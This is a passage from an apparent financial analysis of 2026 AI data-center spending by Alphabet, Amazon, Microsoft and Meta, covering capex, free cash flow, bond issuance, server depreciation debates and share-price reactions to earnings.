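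Part of the backlog is for Google's own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which for years it rented out only through its cloud. In the second quarter of 2026 it began booking revenue from sales of complete TPU systems to a few customers that run them outside Google's data centers. A sale brings the money back sooner than renting, and the customer provides the building and the power, but Google earns revenue only once instead of for years. Managers said on the July call that sales would be small in 2026 and large in 2027, and would lower Google Cloud's margin for a time, according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Alphabet's own AI development gets priority for the chips. The company's inventory, which consists mostly of TPU hardware and devices such as phones, grew from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in six months, so the new business was using up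 cash before it brought in much.

Search revenue also looked healthy until the summer, growing 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. In the second quarter, users clicked on 13% more ads and advertisers paid 3% more per click. Search matters because advertising pays for much of Alphabet's AI spending. The division that contains search, YouTube and subscriptions earned $39.5 billion in operating profit in the second quarter, more than four times as much as Google Cloud.

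### The bills still to come

Depreciation in the first half of 2026 was $13.6 billion, 43% more than a year earlier. Capex doubled over the same period and was almost six times as large as depreciation. Much of the gap consists of equipment and buildings that were not yet in use. These had cost $122.8 billion by the end of June, up from $78.6 billion in December. If 60% of that is equipment that lasts six years and the rest is buildings that last 20, they will add about $15 billion a year to depreciation once they are in use, which is more than half the current yearly rate. That estimate excludes anything bought after June.

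Alphabet had also signed data-center leases worth $85.2 billion that had not yet started. It had agreed to cover up to $43.8 billion more through credit derivatives, contracts that require it to pay if another company defaults. If there were a default, Alphabet could take over the underlying leases, which would be useful if computing power were still scarce but expensive otherwise.

Capital spending affected free cash flow sooner than it affected depreciation. In the second quarter, Alphabet generated $39.1 billion in cash from operations and spent $44.9 billion on capex, leaving free cash flow at minus $5.8 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first quarter of negative free cash flow since Alphabet went public in 2004.

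### The July and October results

| Results published | Cloud revenue growth | Search revenue growth | Free cash flow | Share price reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 29 | 63% | 19% | $10.1 billion | up more than 6%, after hours |
| July 22 | 82% | 17% | −$5.8 billion | down 7.1%, July 23 close |
| October 28 | 103% | 12% | −$9.1 billion | down 12.6%, October 29 close |

Alphabet's shares rose in April after it beat forecasts for cloud revenue and raised its capex guidance. It did both again in July, but the shares fell. The drop on July 23 wiped out $294 billion of market value, the company's largest one-day loss up to then, according to Benzinga's *Alphabet Lost $294 Billion in One Brutal Day*. The main differences from April were the negative cash flow and a budget well above what analysts had expected. A record quarterly profit of $112 billion didn't reassure investors, because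 69% of it was paper gains on Alphabet's stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, according to Fortune.

Alphabet's October results led its Class A shares to close 12.6% lower on Thursday, October 29, their worst day since trading began more than 20 years earlier, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). The company lost nearly $500 billion in market value, according to Miller's *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (2026). Four out of five stocks in the S&P 500 rose that day, so investors were reacting to Alphabet more than to the market as a whole.

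Alphabet's revenue of $127.6 billion was only 0.3% below the forecast. Earnings were $2.12 a share, against a forecast of about $3.01. A fall in the value of the company's investments, chiefly SpaceX, accounted for 55 cents of the gap, but the remaining 34 cents was still a large miss.

Search worried investors most. Its growth slowed from 17% to 12%, even though the number of searches was growing faster than it had in five years. Alphabet partly blamed currency movements, according to MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026). Alphabet also said that questions in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, bring in less advertising money for now. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington told Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) that Google was "cannibalizing its own product" because otherwise a competitor would. Tom Davenport of Babson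 College called the fall in the share price an overreaction and expected Google to find ways to earn money from AI search, as it had with earlier products.

The slowdown cost Alphabet about $2.8 billion of revenue in the quarter, which is tiny compared with $500 billion. But if search grew 12% a year for five years instead of 17%, its revenue would end up 20% lower than it would have been. A fall of 12.6% was reasonable if investors believed that much of the slowdown would last, but too large if the slowdown was mostly due to exchange rates.

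Alphabet's results confirmed June's worry about cash. Capital spending continued to exceed cash from operations, although a European fine of $5.2 billion accounted for more than half of the third-quarter shortfall. Google Cloud's growth sped up twice, contrary to the worry that customers would fail to turn up. Its third-quarter revenue of $30.7 billion beat the forecast of $28.8 billion, though some large investors had hoped for even more. The concern that AI might weaken the search business, whose profits pay for the data centers, drove the record fall, though it had hardly featured in June's selling. This concern also changes what counts as a return, because if Alphabet has to spend heavily on AI just to keep its search users, part of the budget protects existing profit rather than adding to it.

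Buyers in the June offering paid about $353 a share and were down about 18% on the evening of October 28. Alphabet had sold at a good time, before the share price fell and the ten-year government yield climbed to about 5%.

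## Amazon: spending financed with debt

Amazon borrowed to fund its spending, while Alphabet sold shares. In February, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. It raised the forecast to $220 billion in July and kept it there in October, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The total includes robots and satellites as well as AI data centers. Amazon said on its October earnings call that it expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (2026).

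Amazon's 2026 guidance may be too low. Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter and about $172 billion in the first nine months, measured on the cash basis that its guidance uses. The third-quarter figure is slightly less than the $78.7 billion in its breakdown by business. To finish the year at $220 billion, Amazon would have to cut spending by more than a third in the fourth quarter, to about $48 billion, while customers were still waiting for capacity.

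### Cash flow since early 2025

Amazon (2026) reports its cash flow over rolling twelve-month periods, which evens out the holiday season.

| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $113.9 billion | $88.0 billion | $25.9 billion |
| September 2025 | $130.7 billion | $115.9 billion | $14.8 billion |
| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
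| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | −$7.6 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Amazon's cash from operations grew 29% in the year to September 2026, but its capex grew 82%. If Amazon had held capex at the previous year's level, it would have had $52 billion left over, so the shortfall comes from the building program, not from weakness in the existing businesses.

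Most of the decline came in the third quarter, when free cash flow was about $35 billion lower than in the same quarter of 2025. Payments for earlier deliveries may explain some of that, because Amazon's unpaid bills for property and equipment had grown by $20.6 billion in the first half of the year.

Free cash flow also leaves out the money Amazon puts into other companies. In the first half of 2026, it spent $39.8 billion on acquisitions and stakes in private companies, on top of $96.3 billion of capex. Its operations brought in $71.4 billion, about $65 billion less than that combined spending, and it raised $67 billion of long-term debt.

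### The bond sales

Most of that debt came from a single bond sale. In March 2026 Amazon raised the equivalent of $53.8 billion, $37 billion of it in dollars and the rest in euros, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026). The previous record for a corporate bond sale was Verizon's $49 billion in 2013. Amazon needed the money for data centers and for an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Investors placed orders for $158 billion, even though the war had shut the American market for new bonds the day before the sale began.

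Shareholders were less enthusiastic than bond buyers. The $200 billion budget had topped analysts' estimates, and Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B* (2026) described shareholders' growing worry that the AI spending might not pay off. Both groups could be right, because bondholders need Amazon to stay solvent, which its retail and existing cloud businesses make very likely, while shareholders need the new data centers to earn more than they cost.

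By summer, lenders wanted better terms too. *Amazon's $25 billion 'surprise' bond sale dangled extra yield* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Amazon sold another $25 billion of bonds on July 7, bringing its total for the year to $92 billion. Orders were 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times in March, and Amazon had to add about 0.2 percentage points of yield on its longest bonds. Adding that much yield to the whole $25 billion would cost at most about $50 million a year, which Amazon can easily afford. The sale also pushed down the prices of other hyperscalers' bonds. Bank of America wrote that "investors are pushing back", though it did not consider the resistance very significant yet.

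The same bank estimated that the hyperscalers, including Oracle, had issued $194 billion of bonds in 2026 by early July. Amazon's $92 billion equals more than two-fifths of that. All AI-related borrowers had issued $270 billion, almost double the $136 billion for all of 2025. At their pace so far, the hyperscalers would borrow about $375 billion in 2026, close to the $400 billion that John Servidea, a JPMorgan banker who worked on the March sale, had told IFR was a possible upper figure.

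Borrowing became more expensive after that. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 4.4% in late June to about 5% in late October. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon could fund its plan.

### What debt changes for shareholders

Because Amazon is financing new data centers with bonds, its shareholders keep all the profit from them, whereas Alphabet's shareholders now share profit with the buyers of new stock. But Amazon owes interest no matter how much the data centers earn, and it starts paying months or years before a site has customers.

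The hypothetical $10 billion site from earlier earns about $1 billion a year when full and loses about $0.1 billion when half full. If the company borrows half the cost at 5%, it pays $0.25 billion a year in interest. Shareholders then earn about $0.7 billion on the $5 billion they put in if the site is full, a return of 14%. If it is half full, they lose almost $0.4 billion, or 7% of their money, compared with 1% without the debt.

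Amazon as a whole is far from that position. Its interest expense rose from $0.5 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.3 billion a year later, but that was still only about 5% of operating profit. But some of the bonds it sold in July run for 40 years, decades longer than a server lasts.

Borrowing can also make a share price more sensitive to interest rates. In Axios' *How the AI transition is jolting Big Tech stocks* (April 1), Mike Treacy, vice president of risk at the clearinghouse Apex, said technology shares had fallen when the war pushed rates up and recovered when rates came down, because the companies were no longer paying for everything from their own cash. Amazon closed 3.6% higher on March 31.

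A few days of trading during a war are weak evidence, since hopes of peace would have lifted shares anyway. The direct cost of higher interest rates is also modest. One extra percentage point on $92 billion of new debt adds $0.9 billion a year in interest, compared with operating profit of $104 billion in the year to September. Amazon is more exposed to rates on future borrowing. If it needed to borrow $100 billion a year for three years, the same percentage point would cost $3 billion a year by the end. Higher rates would also reduce the present value of the profits that Jassy expects in 2027 and later.

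### The dispute over server life

All of this assumes that Amazon's reported profit is right, and critics say it is too high. If a company spreads the cost of its servers over six years when they earn money for only three, it reports too much profit in the early years and too little, or a loss, later.

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, Fortune (2025) reported. Two months earlier, The Economist had calculated that a three-year life would cut the combined pre-tax profit of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle by $26 billion a year, or about 8%, according to Fortune (2025). Burry's estimate averages about $59 billion a year, but it covers later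 years, when the companies will own far more equipment.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that when electricity is scarce, an old chip takes up power that a newer chip could use to do more work. It predicted that Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, would become uneconomic at any rental price in data centers short of power once the newer Blackwell generation was widely available. Selling the old chips wouldn't help much, because the companies with the spare power and cooling needed to use them are mostly the same ones that want to sell. Old chips would still sell, but at prices too low to justify a life of five or six years.

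Defenders of the longer lives point to old machines that still have customers. The head of AWS said in February 2026 that AWS had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020, according to the blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. The research firm Alpine Macro argued that new software also improves old chips, including the A100. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found strong demand for the H100, which could still offer the best value for some training work. At the time, AWS customers were paying $14 an hour per chip for Blackwell machines.

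So the H100 did not lose its market as soon as Blackwell arrived. But the evidence comes from a shortage, when customers take whatever they can get, so it doesn't show whether the H100 would stay in demand if supply caught up. A chip that runs for six years can also earn most of its money in the first three. Charging the same depreciation every year would then overstate early profit, even if the servers lasted as long as the company assumed.

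Companies have discretion over how long they assume their equipment will last. On January 1, 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five. In its annual report, Amazon (2026) attributed this to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The change cut its 2025 net income by $1.0 billion, a little over 1%.

Meta moved in the opposite direction on the same day. It had been depreciating servers over four to five years and extended that to 5.5 years for most of them. Meta (2025) expected the change to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. It added $2.59 billion to net income, according to the annual report that Hudson Labs quotes. The changes brought the two companies' estimates of server life closer together. Both companies published the changes and their effects, so "fraud" is a poor description even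 if the estimates turn out to be too long.

Amazon's experience gives the critics some support. Deep Quarry reported that Amazon's decision in late 2024 to retire some equipment early cost it $920 million in that quarter alone. Assuming a shorter useful life for equipment also raised depreciation by $1.4 billion, compared with Amazon's forecast of $0.7 billion. The forecast covered only equipment Amazon already owned, while the higher figure includes servers it bought during 2025.

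Depreciating $100 billion of servers over five years adds $20 billion a year to costs, while depreciating them over three adds $33 billion a year. This gap grows with every year of heavy spending. The choice of period affects the profit margin at AWS, which is the main evidence that the spending pays off, but it doesn't affect free cash flow or Amazon's debt.

### What AWS and its chips earn

| Quarter | AWS revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Operating margin |
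|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $33.0 billion | 20% | 34.6% |
| Q4 2025 | $35.6 billion | 24% | 35.0% |
| Q1 2026 | $37.6 billion | 28% | 37.7% |
| Q2 2026 | $42.2 billion | 37% | 39.4% |
| Q3 2026 | $46.0 billion | 39% | 38.7% |

Growth nearly doubled in a year, and the margin rose by about four percentage points. As at Google Cloud, the rising margin suggests that customers were filling the new data centers.

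The method used for Alphabet also gives a rough estimate of Amazon's return. AWS's operating profit grew from $11.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.8 billion a year later. That is an annualized increase of about $25 billion before tax, or 20% of Amazon's total 2025 capex. The true return on cloud equipment could be higher, because part of that capex went to warehouses and other projects, or lower, because some of the gain came from data centers that Amazon leases.

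*Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reported that customers had already booked AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of 2027. AWS's growth in 2026 therefore depended mostly on how fast Amazon could add capacity. Jassy said in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which would come to more than two million a year.

The backlog suggests that demand will last beyond that. It rose from $200 billion in September 2025 (AllMind AI, *Q3 2025 Amazon.com Inc Earnings Call*, 2025) to $578 billion a year later, about three years of sales at the current rate. If Amazon counts both in full, OpenAI's commitment of more than $100 billion and Anthropic's of at least $110 billion make up more than a third of the backlog.

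Jassy expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to pass $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion would take growth of about 18% a year over ten years, or 40% a year over five. The next two years matter more for the return on the current budget. If AWS grows 40% in both years and keeps today's margin, its operating profit would rise by about $68 billion from its current annual rate of $71 billion. That would be a return of about 15% on Amazon's capex for 2026 and 2027, which will probably total at least $440 billion. If AWS grows 20% a year instead, the gain would be only $31 billion, or 7%. The actual return would be even lower, because depreciation would keep rising while sales fell short.

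Amazon's own chips, the AI accelerator Trainium and the general-purpose processor Graviton, could improve those numbers. In its letter to shareholders, Amazon claimed that the second version of Trainium offered about 30% more performance for the price than comparable chips, and that the third improved on the second by another 30% to 40%. Jassy expects that Trainium will eventually save tens of billions of dollars of capex a year and add several percentage points to the operating margin, compared with running AI on other companies' chips. Outsiders can't check the savings, because they depend on what Amazon would otherwise have paid Nvidia.

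The chip business's annualized revenue rose from more than $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $25 billion in the second. Most of the benefit to Amazon still comes from cheaper computing inside AWS. That should begin to change at the end of 2027, when Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud.

### The July and October results

In July, Amazon reported the fastest AWS growth in more than four years and annualized AI revenue at AWS of more than $25 billion, up from $15 billion in the first quarter. Net income more than tripled to $62.6 billion, but it included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains outside the operating business, mainly on Amazon's stake in Anthropic, so it is weak evidence of how the data centers are performing. Operating profit rose 43% to $27.5 billion.

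Amazon released its results after the market closed on October 29, the day of Alphabet's record fall. AWS again grew faster than analysts had forecast. Amazon (2026) reported operating profit of $28.1 billion, above the top of its July forecast, and the highest operating margin in its history. The shares still fell in after-hours trading, at first by 5% according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026), and by 7% according to D'Innocenzio.

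Investors disliked the negative free cash flow, and weak results in the older businesses gave them more reasons to sell. Total revenue of $201.9 billion was slightly below forecasts. Advertising revenue also missed forecasts, and its growth slowed from 26% in the second quarter to 12%. Amazon had moved its Prime Day sale from the third quarter to the second in most large countries, which took about four percentage points off total sales growth and probably hurt advertising too. But analysts had known about the move since summer, and Amazon's forecast of $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion in operating profit for the holiday quarter was also below their expectations.

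Advertising helps pay for Amazon's data centers, as it does for Alphabet's, and AI could threaten that revenue in a similar way. An AI assistant that shops for a customer doesn't look at the ads. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, from its online store.

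## Microsoft: strong cloud demand and the worst month since 2000

Microsoft paid for its data centers mostly with its own cash flow and through leases. As late as October 2026, it had not raised money in the debt markets as Amazon had, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Even so, its shares fell about 17% in June, more than Amazon's or Alphabet's, in what Cingari calls Microsoft's worst month since December 2000.

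The shares had their lowest close on Thursday, June 25, down 21.6% for the month, according to Quartz (2026). They closed 5.7% higher the next day, at $372.97. Michael Burry, who had accused technology companies of understating depreciation, had just disclosed that he had bought options to buy Microsoft shares at a price in the low $700s, valid until 2028.

### Why the shares fell while sales grew

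Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, grew 40% in the March quarter, the latest results investors had in June. Microsoft's total revenue had been growing 16% to 18% a year for eight quarters.

Investors were paying less for each dollar of Microsoft's expected profit. At the end of June, the shares cost 19 times the profit analysts expected over the next 12 months, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The average over the previous ten years was 27 times. At a price of $372.97, that implies an expected profit of about $19.60 per share. The shares had closed May at about $450, or 23 times that profit. The price could therefore have fallen this far in June without any analyst lowering a profit forecast.

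Investors had grown more doubtful since winter. Microsoft's shares lost 23% in the first three months of 2026, and Moneywise (2026) quoted an analyst who was concerned about weak sales of Copilot, the company's AI assistant. In April, Microsoft forecast more capital spending than analysts had expected. Azure's growth beat the company's forecast that quarter, but Bloomberg called it underwhelming. Jack Ablin of Cresset Wealth Advisors, which owns the stock, said Microsoft was "getting hit on two sides with worries about both AI spending and AI disruption".

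### What the budget buys

Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* puts Microsoft's capex at more than $145 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on June 30, 2026. The forecast that worried investors was for calendar 2026. On April 29, Microsoft (2026) said it expected to invest roughly $190 billion that year, including about $25 billion for higher component prices.

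About 13% of the budget therefore bought no extra capacity, since the same equipment and buildings would have cost $165 billion at the old prices. Much of the increase came from memory. The price of DRAM, the memory chips in almost every computer, rose as much as 98% in the first quarter, which greatly benefited the companies that make it.

Higher prices explain a larger share of the growth in spending. Microsoft spent about $72 billion in the second half of 2025, and its April forecast left about $117 billion for the second half of 2026. The company attributed roughly $5 billion of the June quarter's spending to higher component prices, which leaves up to $20 billion of that added cost for the rest of the year. At $20 billion, higher prices would account for more than two-fifths of the planned $45 billion increase.

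Spread over six years, $25 billion adds about $4 billion a year to depreciation, less than 3% of Microsoft's operating profit. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said in July that the price increases affect everyone about equally and that new customer contracts reflect them. Microsoft may therefore lose no ground to its rivals, but either customers pay more for the same computing or shareholders earn a lower return.

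In July, Microsoft (2026) lowered its capex forecast to about $175 billion without planning to build less. It had extended the assumed life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years, which can move some leases out of capex. A lease that covers most of a building's life counts as a finance lease, which resembles a purchase in installments, and Microsoft includes it in capex. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so it can become an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out. The company still pays the rent, which reduces its cash from operations each year. Industry totals that use the $175 billion are not comparable with those published in spring.

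### The argument from scarce capacity

Microsoft mainly defends its spending by saying that customers want more computing than it can supply. In April it expected the shortage to last at least through the end of 2026. New machines therefore start earning money as soon as engineers connect them, without a half-empty period that would reduce the return on a data center. Microsoft opened a site in Wisconsin six weeks early, so it began booking revenue sooner. In the June quarter, its engineers got more work out of existing chips, and Azure customers quickly bought the extra capacity. Microsoft also had a backlog of $677 billion at the end of September, though OpenAI accounts for a large part of it.

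On Microsoft's July call, Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein asked what would happen if the industry built too much. Hood replied that Microsoft could slow its purchases of processors, which are its largest expense and arrive relatively soon after it orders them. It could also delay construction or leave buildings partly empty until demand returned. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, alluded to 1873, when an American railroad boom ended in a financial panic, and said Microsoft had to "run an efficient railroad".

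That flexibility applies only to future purchases. Microsoft spent about two-thirds of its capex in the first half of 2026 on short-lived equipment. If that share held for all $145 billion of its fiscal 2026 capex, it bought about $97 billion of such equipment that year. Over a six-year life, that equipment would add about $16 billion a year to depreciation, whether or not customers keep using it.

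Critics also object that a service can be in short supply at today's prices and still cost more than it earns. The hypothetical $10 billion site makes a profit of about $1 billion a year when full. If customers paid 40% less, the site would still be full but would lose almost $0.3 billion a year. Low prices could also be causing the shortage, because customers use more when they pay less.

Growing use of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, lowered the cloud division's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. On June 1, Microsoft started charging for the assistant by usage. Margins improved, and usage revenue was higher than the company had expected. Continued demand after a price increase is much better evidence of a return on AI spending than demand at the old price.

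Other prices moved in Microsoft's favor. In July, Hood cited prices in the spot market, where customers rent computing power without a long contract, as a sign of the shortage. In the September quarter, Microsoft earned more per token, the small unit of text AI companies use to measure usage. According to Cingari, the veteran investor Ed Yardeni had seen investors starting to question the return on AI spending around the end of June, as token prices fell and cheaper open-source models spread.

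But these prices could fall once enough new data centers open. Microsoft alone plans to roughly double its capacity in two years. By August, some of the world's largest asset managers were asking which companies could keep increasing profits after the shortage eased, according to ChinaTechNews' *Big investors hunt for tomorrow's AI winners as capex angst fades* (2026). The shortage is therefore a better argument for the 2026 budget than for later ones.

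### How Microsoft divides its chips

Azure customers compete for chips with Microsoft's own products and research. In October 2025, Hood told analysts that the shortage affected Azure most, because Microsoft gave priority to products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, security software and GitHub, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. In April 2026, she said that research and replacing old servers also competed with Azure.

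Giving its own products priority can make sense for Microsoft. It earns a rental fee on a chip that customers use through Azure, while a chip running Copilot supports a subscription that may earn more and keep a customer using Microsoft's office software. But no outside customer pays a market price for the chips Microsoft uses itself, so investors can't check whether they earn more.

Azure's growth therefore depends on management's choices as well as demand. In the September quarter, Microsoft gave customers more capacity for Foundry, the Azure service for building applications with AI models. Foundry's revenue more than tripled from a year earlier and was a main reason Azure's growth accelerated. Slower growth in earlier quarters may have understated demand, because customers could not buy capacity that Microsoft was using itself.

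Microsoft also chooses among its customers. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported Nadella's view that selling large amounts of capacity to about four customers is "not a business". Nearly 90% of Microsoft Cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 came from customers other than the companies that build the most advanced AI models, but Microsoft Cloud includes office software. If the model builders' share was all Azure revenue, they accounted for about a fifth of Azure's sales.

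### What Microsoft earns from AI

| Quarter ending | Azure growth | Cloud gross margin | Paid Copilot seats | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 40% | 66% | over 20 million | $31.9 billion | $15.8 billion |
| June 2026 | 43% | 65% | over 30 million | $41.0 billion | $19.6 billion |
| September 2026 | 48% | 66% | no new figure | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |

Microsoft's annualized AI revenue was $37 billion in the March quarter, up 123%, or about $20 billion, from a year earlier. AI still made up only 11% of the company's total revenue, so even very fast growth in AI had a limited effect on the total.

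Copilot brings in much less than Azure. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office work, has a list price of $30 a month per seat, or one user's subscription. Thirty million seats at that price would bring in $10.8 billion a year. But Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in April that many customers paid 20% to 40% less. If every customer did, the total would be $6.5 billion to $8.6 billion. Copilot therefore provides at most about 3% of Microsoft's revenue, though paid seats doubled between January and July.

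The gross margin for Microsoft Cloud, which combines Azure with online office software and other services, was lower than a year earlier in all three quarters. Microsoft says this is largely because Azure, which has lower margins than office software, makes up a growing share of sales. That shift can lower the average even if neither business becomes less profitable. In June, Brad Reback of the investment bank Stifel warned that rising capex was reducing Azure's own gross margin and that profit forecasts looked "meaningfully too high". In October, Microsoft reported that Azure's margin had improved.

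Outsiders can't settle this dispute because Microsoft doesn't publish Azure's profit, whereas Amazon and Alphabet publish profits for their cloud businesses. In October Microsoft gave Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars for the first time, $33.17 billion according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). But it also put Azure and its office software in one division, which makes Azure's profit harder to estimate.

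The available figures still give a rough range for the return. The old cloud division's operating profit grew 31% in the year to the June quarter, or about $15 billion on an annual basis. That is a pre-tax return of about 10% on fiscal 2026 capex of $145 billion. This estimate excludes any profit from Copilot in office software, although Copilot uses some of the equipment. The new combined division's operating profit grew by about $31 billion on an annual basis in the year to September, which would be a return of about 22%. That overstates the return, because office software would have grown without the new data centers. Comparable estimates for Alphabet and Amazon, 16% and 20%, fall within this range.

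### The fear that AI will replace office software

Microsoft has traditionally charged for office software by the number of users. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reduce that number. Companies that use agents may need fewer employees, and therefore fewer subscriptions. If agents can write reports and analyze data, the remaining employees may also have less need for Word and Excel. Keith Fitz-Gerald, a fund manager who owned Microsoft shares, asked, "will we even use a Microsoft suite anymore?"

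This fear probably explains part of June's fall, but less than the worry about spending does. Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, which have no comparable office software business, fell about 10% on average. If Microsoft fell that much because it is a hyperscaler, about seven percentage points of its fall need another explanation. On June 22, when Microsoft closed 3.2% lower, Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that investors appeared to be moving money from software companies into chip stocks. April's disappointment over Azure could also account for some of the seven points. The comparison is crude, because each company had its own problems.

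Revenue from Microsoft's online office software for businesses grew 17% in the September quarter, mostly because revenue per seat rose. The number of paid seats grew only 5%, down from 6% in the two previous quarters. Microsoft also had weaker sales of E3, one of its standard office packages. Seat growth would slow if AI agents were starting to replace users, but a drop of one percentage point is very weak evidence of that.

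Microsoft is trying to earn money from agents by charging for their use on top of the subscription. The number of Copilot customers paying this way grew more than 75% in the September quarter, but Hood expects office workers to adopt usage-based pricing more slowly than programmers. If this pricing succeeds, Microsoft could earn more from a customer even if that customer employs fewer people. Even then, some of Microsoft's AI spending would protect existing office software revenue, much as Alphabet's spending protects search.

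### The July and October results

Microsoft reported its June-quarter results on July 29, six days after Alphabet's shares plunged over its higher budget and negative cash flow. In an interview for *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026), Jason Lemire of Bold Wealth Partners described investors' new attitude to capex as "the less the better."

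Azure grew 43%, above Microsoft's forecast of 39% to 40%, and the company predicted growth of about 45% for the following quarter. Cash from operations rose 30%, but free cash flow fell 23% because capital spending grew faster.

Microsoft's shares closed more than 15% higher on July 30, their biggest daily percentage gain since 2008, according to Gerut (2026). The rise added nearly $450 billion to the company's market value, which Quartz (2026) called the largest one-day gain in value by any company in US history. Microsoft was worth $3.35 trillion at the close, about the same as at the end of May, so the shares had recovered June's entire loss.

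Alphabet's shares had fallen even though it had reported much faster cloud growth. But Microsoft still had positive free cash flow, expected it to stay positive through June 2027, and had not raised its spending plans. The different reactions suggest that investors cared about both demand and how much cash was left after the spending.

The recovery continued. On October 13, a headline from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 put Microsoft's market value back at $4 trillion, roughly a fifth higher than before the June sell-off. After the October 28 results, the shares initially rose more than 4% in after-hours trading, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026).

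Azure grew 48%, beating analysts' average forecast of 44.8%, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Microsoft predicted growth of 49% to 50% for the December quarter. New business bookings fell 12%, mainly because the year-earlier figure included very large Azure contracts.

Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of at least $50 billion, and it lowered its forecast for calendar 2026 to about $170 billion. Some computing capacity it had arranged to get from other companies was late. Microsoft expects much of that capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027, and expects its spending to accelerate again then.

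## Meta: spending without a large cloud business

Meta had the smallest 2026 budget of the four companies, but it had no established cloud business to earn the money back. In April it raised its capex guidance from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. After that it raised only the lower end, to $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October. Meta spent about $86 billion in the first nine months of the year, so reaching even the lower end would require about $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 41% more than in the third.

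Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attributed most of April's budget increase to higher component prices, particularly for memory (*First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). As at Microsoft, much of the extra spending therefore added no computing capacity. The higher budget and mixed user trends "tempered investor sentiment", according to S&P Global's *Meta postQ snapshot* (2026), even though profit had beaten forecasts. Bowman (2026) noted in *ii view* the next day that the shares were already lagging the Nasdaq index for the year. On July 26, Wittenstein and Vlastelica reported that Meta's stock was down 9.8% for 2026. It traded at about 14 times expected profit, compared with a ten-year average of 20.

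### Where a return would appear

A cloud company records a sale when it rents out an accelerator. Meta uses its accelerators to choose which videos and ads people see, and nobody pays for that choice directly. Better recommendations keep people in the app longer, so Meta can show them more ads. Better-matched ads lead to more conversions (purchases and other actions advertisers want), so advertisers will bid more for each ad. Both gains show up in advertising revenue, mixed with the effects of everything else that moves the advertising market.

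Meta's advertising revenue grew 27% in the second quarter of 2026 because the company showed 14% more ads than a year earlier and the average price per ad rose 12%. Meta attributed the extra ads to more users, more time spent in its apps and changes in how many ads it shows. It attributed the higher price to better-performing ads, a stronger economy and currency movements. It did not say how much each factor contributed.

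Much of the computing power isn't for advertising. Zuckerberg said in July that a substantial amount goes to training models at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research group. According to VectorShift's summary of the October 2025 earnings call, finance chief Susan Li expected that group's capital spending to grow most in 2026. Advertising growth is therefore poor evidence of the return on the part of the budget expected to grow most.

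In April, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked Zuckerberg what he was watching to make sure the spending earned a return. Zuckerberg named the quality of the models first, then how many people used the products, then revenue and profitability. He said Meta did not have a "very precise plan for exactly how each product is going to scale".

### Whether Meta rented out capacity

On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said Meta was getting many offers for its computing power "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". He was still considering whether to accept them, because he expected higher margins from selling AI services than from selling the computing power itself.

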